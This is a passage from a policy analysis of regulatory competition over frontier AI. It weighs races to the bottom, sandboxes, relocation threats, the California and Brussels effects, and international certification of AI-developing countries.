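Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, shows how often American politicians make this argument. Senator Cruz, who later introduced the SANDBOX Act, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that January, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that Trump had been right to rescind the previous administration's order, because it had hobbled American companies and China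 obviously would not do the same to its own.

Abiri finds a similar but narrower pattern in China. The government's draft rules on generative AI would have required companies to obtain a licence before launching a service. The final version, issued in July 2023, dropped the general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri admits that the evidence about China's motives is circumstantial, because its officials debate policy in private.

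This doesn't show a race to the bottom. China softened its draft 18 months before Trump rescinded the American order, so it can't have been responding to the rescission. The statements Abiri collects show that American officials use Chinese competition as an argument for lighter rules. But the officials were reacting to China's technical progress, and might have said the same if China's rules had become stricter.

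Abiri also argues that the sacrifice isn't worth making, because the case for it rests on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that a lead will last. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The second is that safety rules slow developers down a great deal. Abiri argues that good rules can speed up development by making requirements predictable. The third is that getting ahead makes a country safer, but its rivals may have the same dangerous capabilities within months.

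His evidence on the burden of rules is mixed. He points out that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months for a security assessment, which undermines the claim that Chinese companies face no rules but also shows that rules can cause serious delays. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that compliance diverts Western companies' engineers and capital while their Chinese competitors face no comparable burden at home. It mainly criticizes the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so its argument has little to do with safety testing.

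If Abiri is right, governments are overestimating s, but they could still race. Suppose s is actually 1 and both governments believe it is 5. Both grant exemptions and end up at −4, whereas they would have stayed at 0 if they had estimated s correctly. In that case, better evidence about what companies gain from weaker rules might stop the race without a treaty.

### Choosing among European sandboxes

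Competition could also weaken standards inside the EU, even though its members share one AI law, because a company can look for the member state with the most accommodating regulatory sandbox. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, calls this "sandbox arbitrage". She expects some developers to prefer a sandbox with a reputation for being easier, whether because its staff know less than the companies they supervise or want to seem friendly to technology.

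The sandboxes waive few rules, so national authorities would compete mainly on how they interpret the law. For example, one might accept fewer tests for bias in a hiring system than another would. The AI Act lets the European Commission issue guidelines so that participation has the same legal effects across the Union, which could make the problem worse. If a lenient authority's exit report helps a company in all 27 countries, most of the people at risk from a poor test live outside the country that ran it.

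Ahern therefore wants the Commission and the AI Board, on which every member state sits, to coordinate the sandboxes closely. She gives no example of a company choosing a sandbox because it was lax, and companies had little choice when she surveyed the member states in June 2025. Only Spain had a sandbox running, with 12 projects selected from 44 applications, and 16 countries had published no detailed plans. But she finds that the countries that moved early hoped to gain a competitive advantage by doing so.

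### Threats to leave

A company can weaken a rule without moving if the government believes it might leave. In the original example, A loses 2 if it grants an exemption. If it refuses, it loses nothing when its developer stays, but 7 when the developer leaves for a country that has granted one. A therefore does better to grant the exemption if it thinks the chance of departure is more than two in seven, or about 29%. The developer knows its plans much better than the government does, and it has a strong reason to exaggerate the chance that it will leave.

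OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known threat of this kind in May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Techyes reports that he criticised the draft and said, "if we can't comply we will cease operating". A day later he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Carrying out the threat would have deprived European customers of a service and cost OpenAI its European revenue. The final act still imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, though it is hard to know whether those duties would have been stricter without such pressure.

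Companies usually make the point more politely. In April 2025, Abiri notes, OpenAI told a British consultation on AI and copyright that companies decide where to train models partly based on regulatory clarity and ease of compliance, and that investment and talent would follow. A month earlier, Anthropic warned the US government that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but because of an energy shortage rather than safety rules.

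OpenAI's location also came up when it wanted to turn its business into a for-profit company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating whether the plan broke the state's charity law. Loizos (2025), in *OpenAI denies that it's weighing a 'last-ditch' California exit amid regulatory pressure*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that executives had discussed leaving the state, which OpenAI denied. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*, the company spent months presenting itself as the economic heart of California, subtly hinting at what the state could lose. Altman then reportedly told Bonta that he would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the plan.

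California Attorney General Bonta decided in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalisation. MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025) lists the concessions he obtained, including promises to prioritise safety and to remain in California. OpenAI's presence in the state had evidently become something to bargain over. But Bonta also obtained a safety commitment, so the episode doesn't show that the prospect of losing the company lowered a safety standard.

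Colorado is a clearer case of a government retreating. Its 2024 AI law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and health care. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) reports that more than 300 business leaders argued that regulation was driving companies out of the state. The data company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in early 2026, after naming the law as a possible burden in its securities filings. That May, legislators were considering a bill to replace the law with a narrower one that would start later and give companies time to correct violations.

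Threats to leave were only part of the pressure on Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to overturn the law, and the US Justice Department had joined the lawsuit. The governor, Jared Polis, agreed with the White House's general aim of overriding state AI laws, and said far more companies were moving in than leaving. Brianna Titone, a legislator who co-sponsored the 2024 law, called the relocation threats "a scare tactic". The law dealt with discrimination, so the case is better evidence of how states respond to pressure from business than of what happens with frontier safety.

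### What the argument has to assume

Exemptions can start a race only if developers can move, or can at least persuade governments that they can. Moving may be harder than companies suggest. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could easily use export controls to stop a frontier company from leaving, and probably would.

People who fear a race to the bottom can argue that a company could build its next data centre abroad without relocating entirely. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses the term "regulatory flight" for when organisations decide not to develop technology in places with stricter rules. A country can lose investment this way even if no company visibly leaves. This argument is weaker for the US, whose government could also restrict where American companies train their models abroad.

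A race to the bottom also requires governments to loosen their rules in response to one another, and recent events don't fit this well. Since Trump's order of January 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, and the European Commission has started to enforce the EU's. Supporters of the argument could say that these laws would have been stricter without foreign competition, or that governments haven't yet had time to react. Both are possible, but the first is very hard to test, because nobody can observe the law a legislature would otherwise have passed.

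Finally, importing countries must be unable or unwilling to make m large enough. The EU AI Act seems to contradict this, since it applies to models sold in Europe wherever their developers are based. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can still find opportunities for arbitrage. They might operate from a permissive country and reach customers in a stricter one through intermediaries, a route that Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes in general terms.

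Lancieri and colleagues add that enforcing a strict standard can hurt the importing country too. Meta and Apple delayed or withheld some AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. If voters blame their government when they miss out on new products, it may relax its rules before the developer complies. For this and other reasons, Lancieri and colleagues doubt that EU rules will become the worldwide standard for AI.

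A large enough group of importing countries would be harder to resist. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that uneven adoption of rules creates "regulatory havens", but suggests that basic agreement among the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter arbitrage. A developer could still train its models in a haven, but it would struggle to make much money from them if all three markets applied the same rules. The agreement would need support from the US government, which has lately been trying to weaken state AI laws.

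## The case for letting jurisdictions compete and experiment

Some economists and lawyers would regard a common standard as a loss even if it prevented a race to the bottom, because people want different things from government and nobody knows in advance which rules will work. On this view, jurisdictions should offer different rules, see which ones people and companies choose, and copy those that do well.

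### Shopping for a government

In the 1950s, leading economists thought that no market could show how much a government should spend on public goods such as policing, because people who wanted the service would understate their interest to avoid paying for it. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that local services were an exception because people can choose where to live. Someone leaving the city can choose a suburb with expensive schools or one with a municipal golf course. Moving there reveals what she wants and commits her to paying for it, much as shopping does. With enough suburbs to choose from, most people can find one close to their tastes.

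Tiebout's model assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. It also assumes that towns try to attract residents when they are below their ideal size and discourage them when they are above it, and that nothing one town does helps or harms another. Tiebout knew that this last assumption was often false, since a town suffers if its neighbour neglects law enforcement. Where such effects are large, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated", citing the state police and the FBI as examples.

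Frontier AI fits the conditions of Tiebout's model badly. There are only a few developers. In Tiebout's model, the people who move also live with the result, but a developer that moves to Patagonia chooses the rules for everyone its AI might harm. Someone in Chile who dislikes those rules can't escape them by moving to Peru.

### Delaware as a race to the top

Cary saw a similar problem in Delaware, where managers chose the law and shareholders had to accept it. Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that if a state's law lets managers cheat shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in companies incorporated there. Those companies will find it harder to raise money, and a rival may buy one cheaply and dismiss its managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore choose a state whose law investors like.

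*The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) reviews the evidence for Winter's view. Eight studies compared share prices around the time companies announced a move to another state, usually Delaware, with the prices predicted by a market model. All eight found gains, though some were only marginally significant, and the average was 1.28%. If Cary were right, prices should have fallen. Companies often announce new business plans at the same time, which could explain the gains, but Romano found no significant difference between moves that accompanied different kinds of plan.

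Newer evidence is less encouraging. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) covers 47 recent announcements, after which share prices fell by an average of 0.22%. Results varied so much between companies that this average is indistinguishable from zero. The finding doesn't refute the older studies, since several well-known companies have recently moved out of Delaware rather than into it.

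Romano regards state takeover laws as the best evidence against her position. More than forty states have made hostile takeovers harder, often at the request of a local company that feared one. These laws weaken the threat that is supposed to discipline managers. The most comprehensive study, of forty such laws, found that they reduced share prices by about 0.4%. Romano replies that Delaware adopted its law late and made it milder than most. When Pennsylvania passed an unusually harsh law, investors pressed companies to opt out, and most public companies did.

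Scholars also disagree about what constrains Delaware. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that the main pressure comes from the federal government, which takes over important issues or threatens to. Romano objects that nobody could disprove this, because any Delaware law that survives can count as one that Washington tolerates. If Roe is right, Delaware's success shows that competition can work above a federal floor. The United States has no such floor for frontier developers, and no world government exists to impose one on competing countries.

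Romano's argument also depends on company law having no significant effects on outsiders. The law's costs and benefits fall on managers and shareholders, and share prices reflect what shareholders expect. But people injured by an AI model may own no shares in its developer, so a rise in the share price after the developer moved to another jurisdiction would not show that the new rules were better for them.

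### Rules written too early

The modern case for experimenting with AI regulation relies more on how little regulators know than on differences in what people want. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs, Wolf-Georg Ringe, a professor of law and finance at the University of Hamburg, argues that ordinary legislation is too slow for AI and too hard to revise. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Ringe considered the text outdated before the EU adopted it. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators could respond quickly to new products and learn about them alongside the companies, while controlled tests protected consumers.

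Ringe thought the draft's sandbox provisions resembled a "symbolic marketing trick" because they did not let national authorities depart from the Act. He wanted a real "experimentation clause" that would let those authorities apply the law flexibly. The final Act made sandboxes compulsory for member states but left its duties in place. Ringe also admitted that a good sandbox needs expensive expert staff and that a bad one could have inadequate safeguards.

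Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* gives an example of a rule that might need correcting. The US Food and Drug Administration may have to approve even minor adjustments to a device that reads images of the heart, although the device could improve each time it receives data from more patients. Under the SANDBOX Act, the agency could relax this requirement for one product and see what happened. The foundation adds that agencies may accept a temporary waiver where permanent deregulation would be too unpopular.

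Other supporters want different things from the bill. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, the software industry group BSA values sandboxes as places to experiment with methods for evaluating AI. Americans for Tax Reform wants a list of "every dumb rule standing in the way" so that Congress can get rid of them. The Abundance Institute likes that the bill "flips the burden onto regulators". Americans for Tax Reform seems to have judged the rules already, whereas a real experiment, like the one BSA describes, has to allow for the possibility that a rule was right.

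Supporters of experiments also argue that mistakes stay local. Romano traces this idea to Justice Louis Brandeis, who in 1932 praised the American states as laboratories for new policies. Utah, for example, gave regulatory relief to ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for teenagers. If that trial went badly, it would mostly hurt people in Utah, and other states could learn from it.

States can also experiment by adding duties. In July 2026, for example, Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Yet some supporters of the SANDBOX Act want less of this variety, so one can evidently favour waivers without wanting jurisdictions to compete. In their endorsements of the Act, Alliance for the Future and the American Innovators Network both warn against a "patchwork" of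 state laws.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose a rule costs companies $10 million a year, and the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that it is useless because the danger it guards against isn't real. The regulator can waive the rule for one year to find out. Otherwise, the rule will stay in force for this year and five more.

The waiver saves 10 this year, in millions of dollars, whether or not the danger is real. If the trial shows that the rule is useless, the government repeals it and saves another 50 over the next five years. The chance of that is 40%, so the expected saving is 20. Against this, let X be the harm that the waiver might cause this year, multiplied by the 60% chance that the danger is real. The expected gain is then

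**10 + 20 − X = 30 − X**

If a real danger would cause 20 in harm during the year, X is 12. The government would be right not to repeal the rule outright, because the rule prevents 12 in expected harm each year and costs 10. But the one-year trial is worthwhile, with an expected gain of 18. The trial stops being worthwhile when X reaches 30, whereas it would stop at 10 if it taught the regulator nothing. The difference of 20 is the value of learning, l in the inequality s + l > h + m.

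A smaller trial can do even better. A waiver that covers a tenth of the industry saves only 1, but it also causes only a tenth of the harm, and the regulator may learn just as much. If so, the expected gain is 21 − 0.1X, which is positive as long as X is below 210. This is why supporters like sandboxes that admit a few companies at a time.

### When a trial teaches little or can't be undone

These results depend on the trial revealing whether the danger is real, which it probably won't do if the danger is a rare catastrophe. Suppose that, if the danger is real, waiving the rule has a 1% chance of causing an accident in the trial year. A year without an accident would then raise the regulator's estimate that the rule is useless from 40% to only 40.2%. That would give the regulator no good reason to repeal the rule, so the value of learning would be zero. The trial would save $10 million and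 carry a 0.6% chance of an accident, so it would not be worth running if the accident would cost more than about $1.7 billion.

A defender could reply that regulators needn't wait for accidents, because they can learn a lot in a week by testing whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. This is a good reply when the waived rule concerns something else, such as a delay before release, but not when the waiver removes the testing requirement itself, because that also removes the evidence the trial was meant to produce.

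The calculation also assumes that the government can restore the rule after a year and stop the harm. A company can withdraw a faulty heart scanner from hospitals, but if someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run the model on suitable hardware), nobody can recall the copies. If the expected harm continues at X in each of the five later years, the expected gain is 30 − 6X, and the trial stops being worthwhile when X reaches 5 instead of 30.

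A trial's harms and benefits can also spread to other countries. If nine-tenths of the harm falls abroad, a host that cares only about its own people will keep running the trial until X reaches 300, ten times the level at which the world as a whole starts to lose. But other countries with the same useless rule could repeal it using the results, without running a trial of their own, so a selfish host may run too few safe experiments as well as too many dangerous ones. Other countries can learn from a trial only if regulators share the results. *Learning from Practice* (2025), from the data policy think tank CIPL, warns that publishing reports at the end of a trial may achieve little if other regulators don't use them.

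Defenders of waivers have three main ways to limit the harm. The first is a floor of rules that no regulator can waive, like the prohibitions Texas keeps in force for companies in its sandbox. A floor works well if the government that sets it answers to the people at risk, but a government may set it too low when the harm would fall abroad.

The second safeguard is a cap on scale. Limiting a medical chatbot to 1,000 patients limits the number of people it can mislead. The same cap would do much less to limit harm from a frontier model, because one user might be enough to cause a disaster, and someone who stole the model could use it without an account.

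The third is liability. A company that consumers can still sue, as they could under the SANDBOX Act, has a reason to be careful even with a waiver. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, so a developer worth $50 billion that caused a $1 trillion accident would pay at most a twentieth of the damage. Foreign victims would also need a court that would hear their case and could collect the money.

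### Competing regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic propose a way to combine a firm standard with competition. A government would set the required outcome and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete on cost and method, and any that failed to achieve the outcome could lose its licence.

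For example, a government might require high confidence that a frontier model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. A panel of experts would approve testing companies that could provide that confidence, and each developer would choose one of them. A testing company that found a cheaper and equally reliable method would win customers, but one that ignored dangerous results should lose its licence.

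The system could also work across borders without a treaty. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition, some of which audit the training data while others test the finished system or convene human juries. Canada licenses all seven, Japan licenses all but the one that uses juries, and the United Arab Emirates licenses all but the three that audit training data. A company can hire one regulator licensed in all three countries, even if each country sets different fairness targets. Poorer countries could rely on the checks that richer ones had already made.

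Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this kind of competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, and frontier AI may be close to that situation. A private regulator with three clients would lose about a third of its business if one left, so it would have a strong incentive to be lenient. The government would have to supervise private regulators closely, and Hadfield and Clark give examples of governments failing to provide adequate oversight. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and American aviation authorities badly underfunded their oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

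California has adopted part of the idea. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on how independent organisations can verify AI systems and another that creates a register of AI auditors. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) reports that the state is to certify verifiers by 2028. She also describes an awkward precedent in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used computing credits that OpenAI had paid for to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would create federal licences for similar verifiers.

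### When strictness attracts developers

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary system in which developers have their models verified to gain a trusted signal and more legal clarity. If legal clarity meant less liability, developers might join mainly for the exemption. But if customers value the signal, governments could end up competing to raise standards.

Suppose a developer sells $2 billion of services a year to banks and hospitals, and basing itself in a country with a strict regulator would cost it $50 million a year more than basing itself in a lenient one. If the strict regulator's approval increases sales by 5%, and the developer keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar, it gains $60 million and chooses the strict country. Lenient countries then have to tighten their rules to attract it. In the exemption inequality, s becomes negative, because a country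 that exempts developers drives investment away. But if approval increases sales by only 4%, the developer gains only $48 million and prefers the lenient country.

Investors could have the same effect. CIPL notes that a regulator's involvement can increase investors' and consumers' confidence in a product. But they have to believe that the regulator will stay strict. Delaware's promise to keep its law good for companies is credible partly because the state has become dependent on them. It has collected at least a fifth of its tax revenue from incorporations in most years since 1992, and would risk losing that revenue if its law got worse for them. It also has expert judges, and needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of its legislature to change its corporation code.

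That history is less reassuring for AI safety. A country that earned a fifth of its revenue from AI developers would be very reluctant to shut one down. It would stay strict only if developers wanted a strict regulator, and some might not. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is “DExit” real?* (2026) lists Tesla, SpaceX and Dropbox among the companies that left Delaware around the time of several high-profile court decisions, though the total remains modest. Another post on Oxford Law Blogs forecasts that Delaware will keep companies with widely dispersed shareholders, which value its courts, while Nevada and Texas attract those with controlling owners. AI developers could divide in the same way: those that sell to hospitals might choose a strict regulator, while others go wherever the rules are lightest.

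Customers also pay mainly to avoid risks they bear themselves. A hospital would pay for a regulator's assurance that a model reads scans correctly. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that the same model helps someone start a pandemic, since nearly all the victims would be other people. A government that wanted customers to take that risk seriously would probably have to require verification before the model could be sold.

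## The case that importing markets can hold the standard

A government can require verification before sale even if the developer is in another country. If enough large markets did so, a host with lax rules would have much less to offer, because a developer that moved there would still have to satisfy the countries where its customers live. Those countries raise m, the cost of lost market access in the exemption inequality. The idea comes from research on car emissions.

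### How California's rules travelled

In the 1970s Los Angeles had severe smog, and Congress let California set stricter limits on car emissions than other states. Carmakers complied because they could not afford to lose such a large market, and it was often cheaper to build every car to California's standard than to make two versions. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect", and in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022) he describes how it reached Europe. German carmakers sold many of their cars in California, so they pressed for European rules as close as possible to the ones they already had to meet.

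*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) explains why a carmaker that builds cleaner cars for export might want a stricter law at home. Selling the same design everywhere lowers its costs, and the law burdens domestic competitors that have never had to build the cleaner car.

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, looked for this pattern in up to 147 developing countries. They graded each country's emission standard from 0 to 4 and measured its exports of cars and parts to countries with strict standards. A country one standard deviation higher on this export measure had about 90% higher odds of a standard one step stricter. The link also held when they followed countries from 1993 to 2008, so fixed differences between countries probably don't explain it.

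California's influence looks much weaker beyond cars. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) examined overall spending on pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* and found at best a minor role for California. Vogel accepted that the California effect may apply mainly to rules about products. A country can turn away a dirty car at the border, but steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so exporting steel gives the furnace's owner no reason to clean it up.

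### Bradford's five conditions

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) applies Vogel's idea to the EU and sets out five conditions under which one market's rules can spread around the world without a treaty. Bradford calls this the "Brussels Effect". Frontier AI meets some of the conditions much better than others.

The importing market has to be large compared with the exporter's other sales and with the cost of complying. An EU directive on scrapping old cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars there, but it influenced Japanese and Korean ones. Most frontier developers would probably find the EU too valuable to give up. A country of five million people would have far less influence over them.

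The government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write and enforce good rules, and the power to shut out companies that break them. The EU has the power, since the European Commission can restrict or recall a model, but its expertise is less certain. *Global AI Governance* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, late 2024) put the planned budget of the EU's AI Office at €46.5 million, while Britain had set aside €116 million for its AI Safety Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them.

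Bradford's next condition is a preference for strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell everywhere else too, so a laxer government can't undo the effect by cutting its own rules. But preferences change. The United States set the world's consumer and environmental standards until the 1980s, when Europe began to overtake it.

The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move. Consumers tend to stay where they are, but Bradford notes that a shipping company can choose its flag and a corporation can choose where to incorporate. A hospital in France can't easily move either, but Larkspur, the hypothetical developer that trains its models in a desert country, can. A rule about what the hospital may buy is therefore much harder to escape than a rule about how Larkspur must train its models.

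Finally, the product must be "non-divisible", meaning it is impractical to keep different standards in different markets. Sometimes the reason is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval made no difference, because two companies can't merge in only one market. More often the reason is cost. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that some rules would require "early forking", where a developer changes a fundamental feature early on and then has to maintain two versions of its technology. A frontier developer is unlikely to train a second large model to take advantage of weaker rules elsewhere, but it can easily vary its filters, labels and launch dates by country.

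### Before and after release

These conditions favour rules about release. Suppose the EU lets developers sell a model only if they have tested whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. Larkspur's European customers would stay in Europe if it moved to the desert, so it would still need to run the test to sell to them. Because it has only one model, it would run the test once, and the results would apply equally to the copy it sells in Brazil.

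Rules about training are harder to enforce. If the EU required Larkspur to protect its model against theft during training, Larkspur would again have little reason to train a less secure version for other markets. But the EU could not tell from the finished model how well Larkspur had guarded it, just as it cannot tell the state of the furnace from the steel. To find out, it would need evidence from a data centre in a country that has promised to exempt Larkspur from regulation.

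Importing countries have even less influence over models that a developer uses only internally. Suppose Larkspur never sells its most capable model, but its staff use it to write software and to help design a smaller model, which passes every European test. The EU can refuse the smaller model, but it can't refuse a model that isn't for sale. This means m is zero for the internal model, however dangerous that model is, unless importing countries also refuse what Larkspur makes with it.

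### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries rather than companies. The IAIO would check whether a country had adopted a set of minimum standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would then refuse goods "whose supply chains embody AI from non-IAIO-certified jurisdictions". If the desert country were uncertified, France would refuse Larkspur's smaller model because AI from that country had helped to design it.

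The standards would require each country to license three kinds of activity. Anyone developing or deploying a model above a threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, would have to give the national regulator advance information about the project and have the model's risks evaluated. Companies that train large models would also need a licence, which would depend partly on their security. So would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and they could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The suggested threshold for models now looks low, at a hundredth of California's.

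Certified countries could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified ones. This would reduce s, the investment that a host can attract, because a data centre without chips is worth little. If a chip ban cut s to zero in the earlier example, exempting would leave the host worse off even with full market access, since it would gain 1 from learning and suffer 2 in harm.

Governments often leave it to others to enforce international agreements. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. They acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch and could unravel if an important market left.

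Certifying countries also helps protect secrets. An international body that inspected the leading developers might learn techniques that rival governments would like to steal. Under the proposal, each country's own regulator would normally inspect its companies, and the IAIO would assess the regulator. A country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.

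### Lessons from aviation, shipping and finance

The closest model for the proposal is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each country oversees its airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against those standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short. An airline with safe planes may therefore lose access to American airports because its government is a poor regulator, which gives it a strong reason to want better regulation at home.

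Trager and colleagues borrow shipping's combination of international audits of governments and the power of individual ports to detain or turn away ships. They also borrow the Financial Action Task Force's practice of checking both whether a country's laws exist and whether they work. The task force sets standards against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls.

Trager and colleagues cite aviation's record as a reason for optimism. The world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, despite a many thousandfold increase in passengers. It is unclear from those figures how much of the improvement came from auditing governments, because aircraft, engines and air traffic control also improved greatly. Aviation authorities also know which country an aeroplane comes from, whereas a customs officer can't tell from a piece of software whether a model trained in an exempt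 jurisdiction helped to write it. Trager and colleagues mention techniques for tracking the origin of digital goods, but these would be of limited use against a company that wanted to hide its methods.

Trade law would probably allow some restrictions of this kind. World Trade Organization agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life and health or essential security interests. A government using the life and health exception may have to show that its measure is necessary, which depends partly on whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The host could argue that France should test each of the company's models instead of refusing them all. France could reply that testing a finished model doesn't show how safely the company trained it. France's case would be stronger if many countries had agreed on the standard it was applying.

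### What countries that only use AI can do

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but they do have banks, hospitals and software companies that adapt foreign models for local use. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, writing on the University of Oxford's law blogs, call these deployers. Because deployers are within the country, its government can punish them without help from abroad.

Hacker and colleagues also expect deployers to be easier to regulate than the technology giants. Adapting a model costs far less than training one, so small companies can compete, and those that obey the rules have reason to report rivals that don't. Deployers also want their suppliers to provide safer models and share the liability. If a government held hospitals responsible for an AI system's mistakes, for example, the hospitals might refuse to buy a model without evidence of testing. The government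 could thus influence a foreign developer without taking it to court.

This influence works best for harms that occur where a business uses the model. It would do little to stop someone from stealing a model's weights in another country, and it may not cover people who use a foreign chatbot directly. Hacker and colleagues accept that regulating local deployers can't deal with every risk, and that only a handful of governments can enforce their rules on developers abroad.

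They advise the others to form coalitions and work through technical standards bodies, where each country usually has one vote. The EU AI Act gives such standards legal force, since a company that follows the relevant ones can presume it complies with the Act.

Small markets could also hold the standard by adopting it together. Suppose a safety standard costs a developer $300 million a year to meet, and ten countries each bring the developer $100 million in annual profit. If one country adopted the standard alone, the developer would leave that market. If all ten adopted it, leaving would lose the developer $1 billion a year, so it would do better to comply.

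### The fear of losing access

An importing country may not dare to make that threat. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers need the best AI but have almost no chance of building it themselves. Companies with weaker models could lose business to foreign rivals, and a government with weaker models might struggle to defend its networks against hackers with better ones. A foreign supplier could raise its prices, cut back the service when computing power is scarce, or in the worst case shut it off, and countries can't stockpile access to AI the way they can stockpile oil.

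If Leicht is right, refusing a model could hurt the importing country more than the developer. Voters would notice a missing service immediately but might never notice a catastrophe that strict rules had prevented. The pressure to relax the rules would be greatest if every leading developer refused to comply. If only one refused, its rivals could take its customers, and the importing country would lose much less.

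Leicht also points out that cutting off a country would badly damage the exporter's reputation and its companies' business. He recommends contracts with several suppliers, software that lets users switch between models, and a less capable model from a close ally as a fallback. These suggestions are meant to keep access rather than enforce safety rules, but a country with several suppliers could also turn one away and still have the others.

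### When the home state objects

Bradford argued that foreign governments could do little about the Brussels Effect, but one of her own examples suggests that they sometimes can. The EU required airlines to buy permits for all the emissions from flights to and from Europe, even though only 9% of the emissions from a flight between San Francisco and London occurred in EU airspace. After the United States and China objected, the EU exempted flights to and from other continents.

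The United States has even more leverage in AI, because it is home to most of the leading developers. Leicht notes that the US government is increasingly interested in using technology deals to win concessions in other areas of foreign policy. He suggests that importing countries negotiate together and use the parts of the supply chain they control. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips.

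It therefore matters a great deal which country is the host. Importing countries could easily refuse models trained in Patagonia, because they would have plenty of others to choose from. If the United States lowered its standards and lost its certificate, importing countries would have to give up most of the best models or abandon the rule. Trager and colleagues recognise that powerful countries' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. They suggest giving the most advanced AI countries a guaranteed say in running the IAIO, which might persuade the United States to join but could also help it weaken the standards.

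### Whether the EU's standard has spread

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that companies would sell products that met some of its rules in other countries as well, and that other governments would copy parts of it. They expected companies to follow EU rules on matters such as risk management and cybersecurity abroad, but thought this less likely for products with regional markets, such as credit scoring.

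The evidence so far is mixed. Meta and Apple split the market by holding some models back from Europe instead of selling one compliant version everywhere. The EU can still protect Europeans who use the models it admits, but Europeans remain exposed to harm that crosses borders. For example, if a model unavailable in France helped someone elsewhere start a pandemic, the disease would still spread to people in France.

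American states' frontier AI laws resemble the EU's in some ways, but they also reflect what leading developers were already doing, so it is hard to know how much the EU influenced them. The clearest case of copying is New York's law, which followed California's.

The EU's July 2026 amendment delayed other parts of the AI Act but left the duties on the most advanced models in force. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only months ago, so it is too early to know whether the Commission would keep a leading American model off the market if the developer refused to comply.

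## Whether frontier AI development can move

An exemption attracts investment only if developers can bring part of their business to the country that grants it. If developers can't move, s in the exemption inequality is close to zero and governments have little reason to cut their standards.

### How Washington could block a departure

Most leading developers are American, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, thinks the US president could keep them in the country without asking Congress. A company that left would be free of American control only if it took its chips, staff, money and model weights with it. If it moved its headquarters but kept renting computers from an American cloud company, the US government could still put pressure on it.

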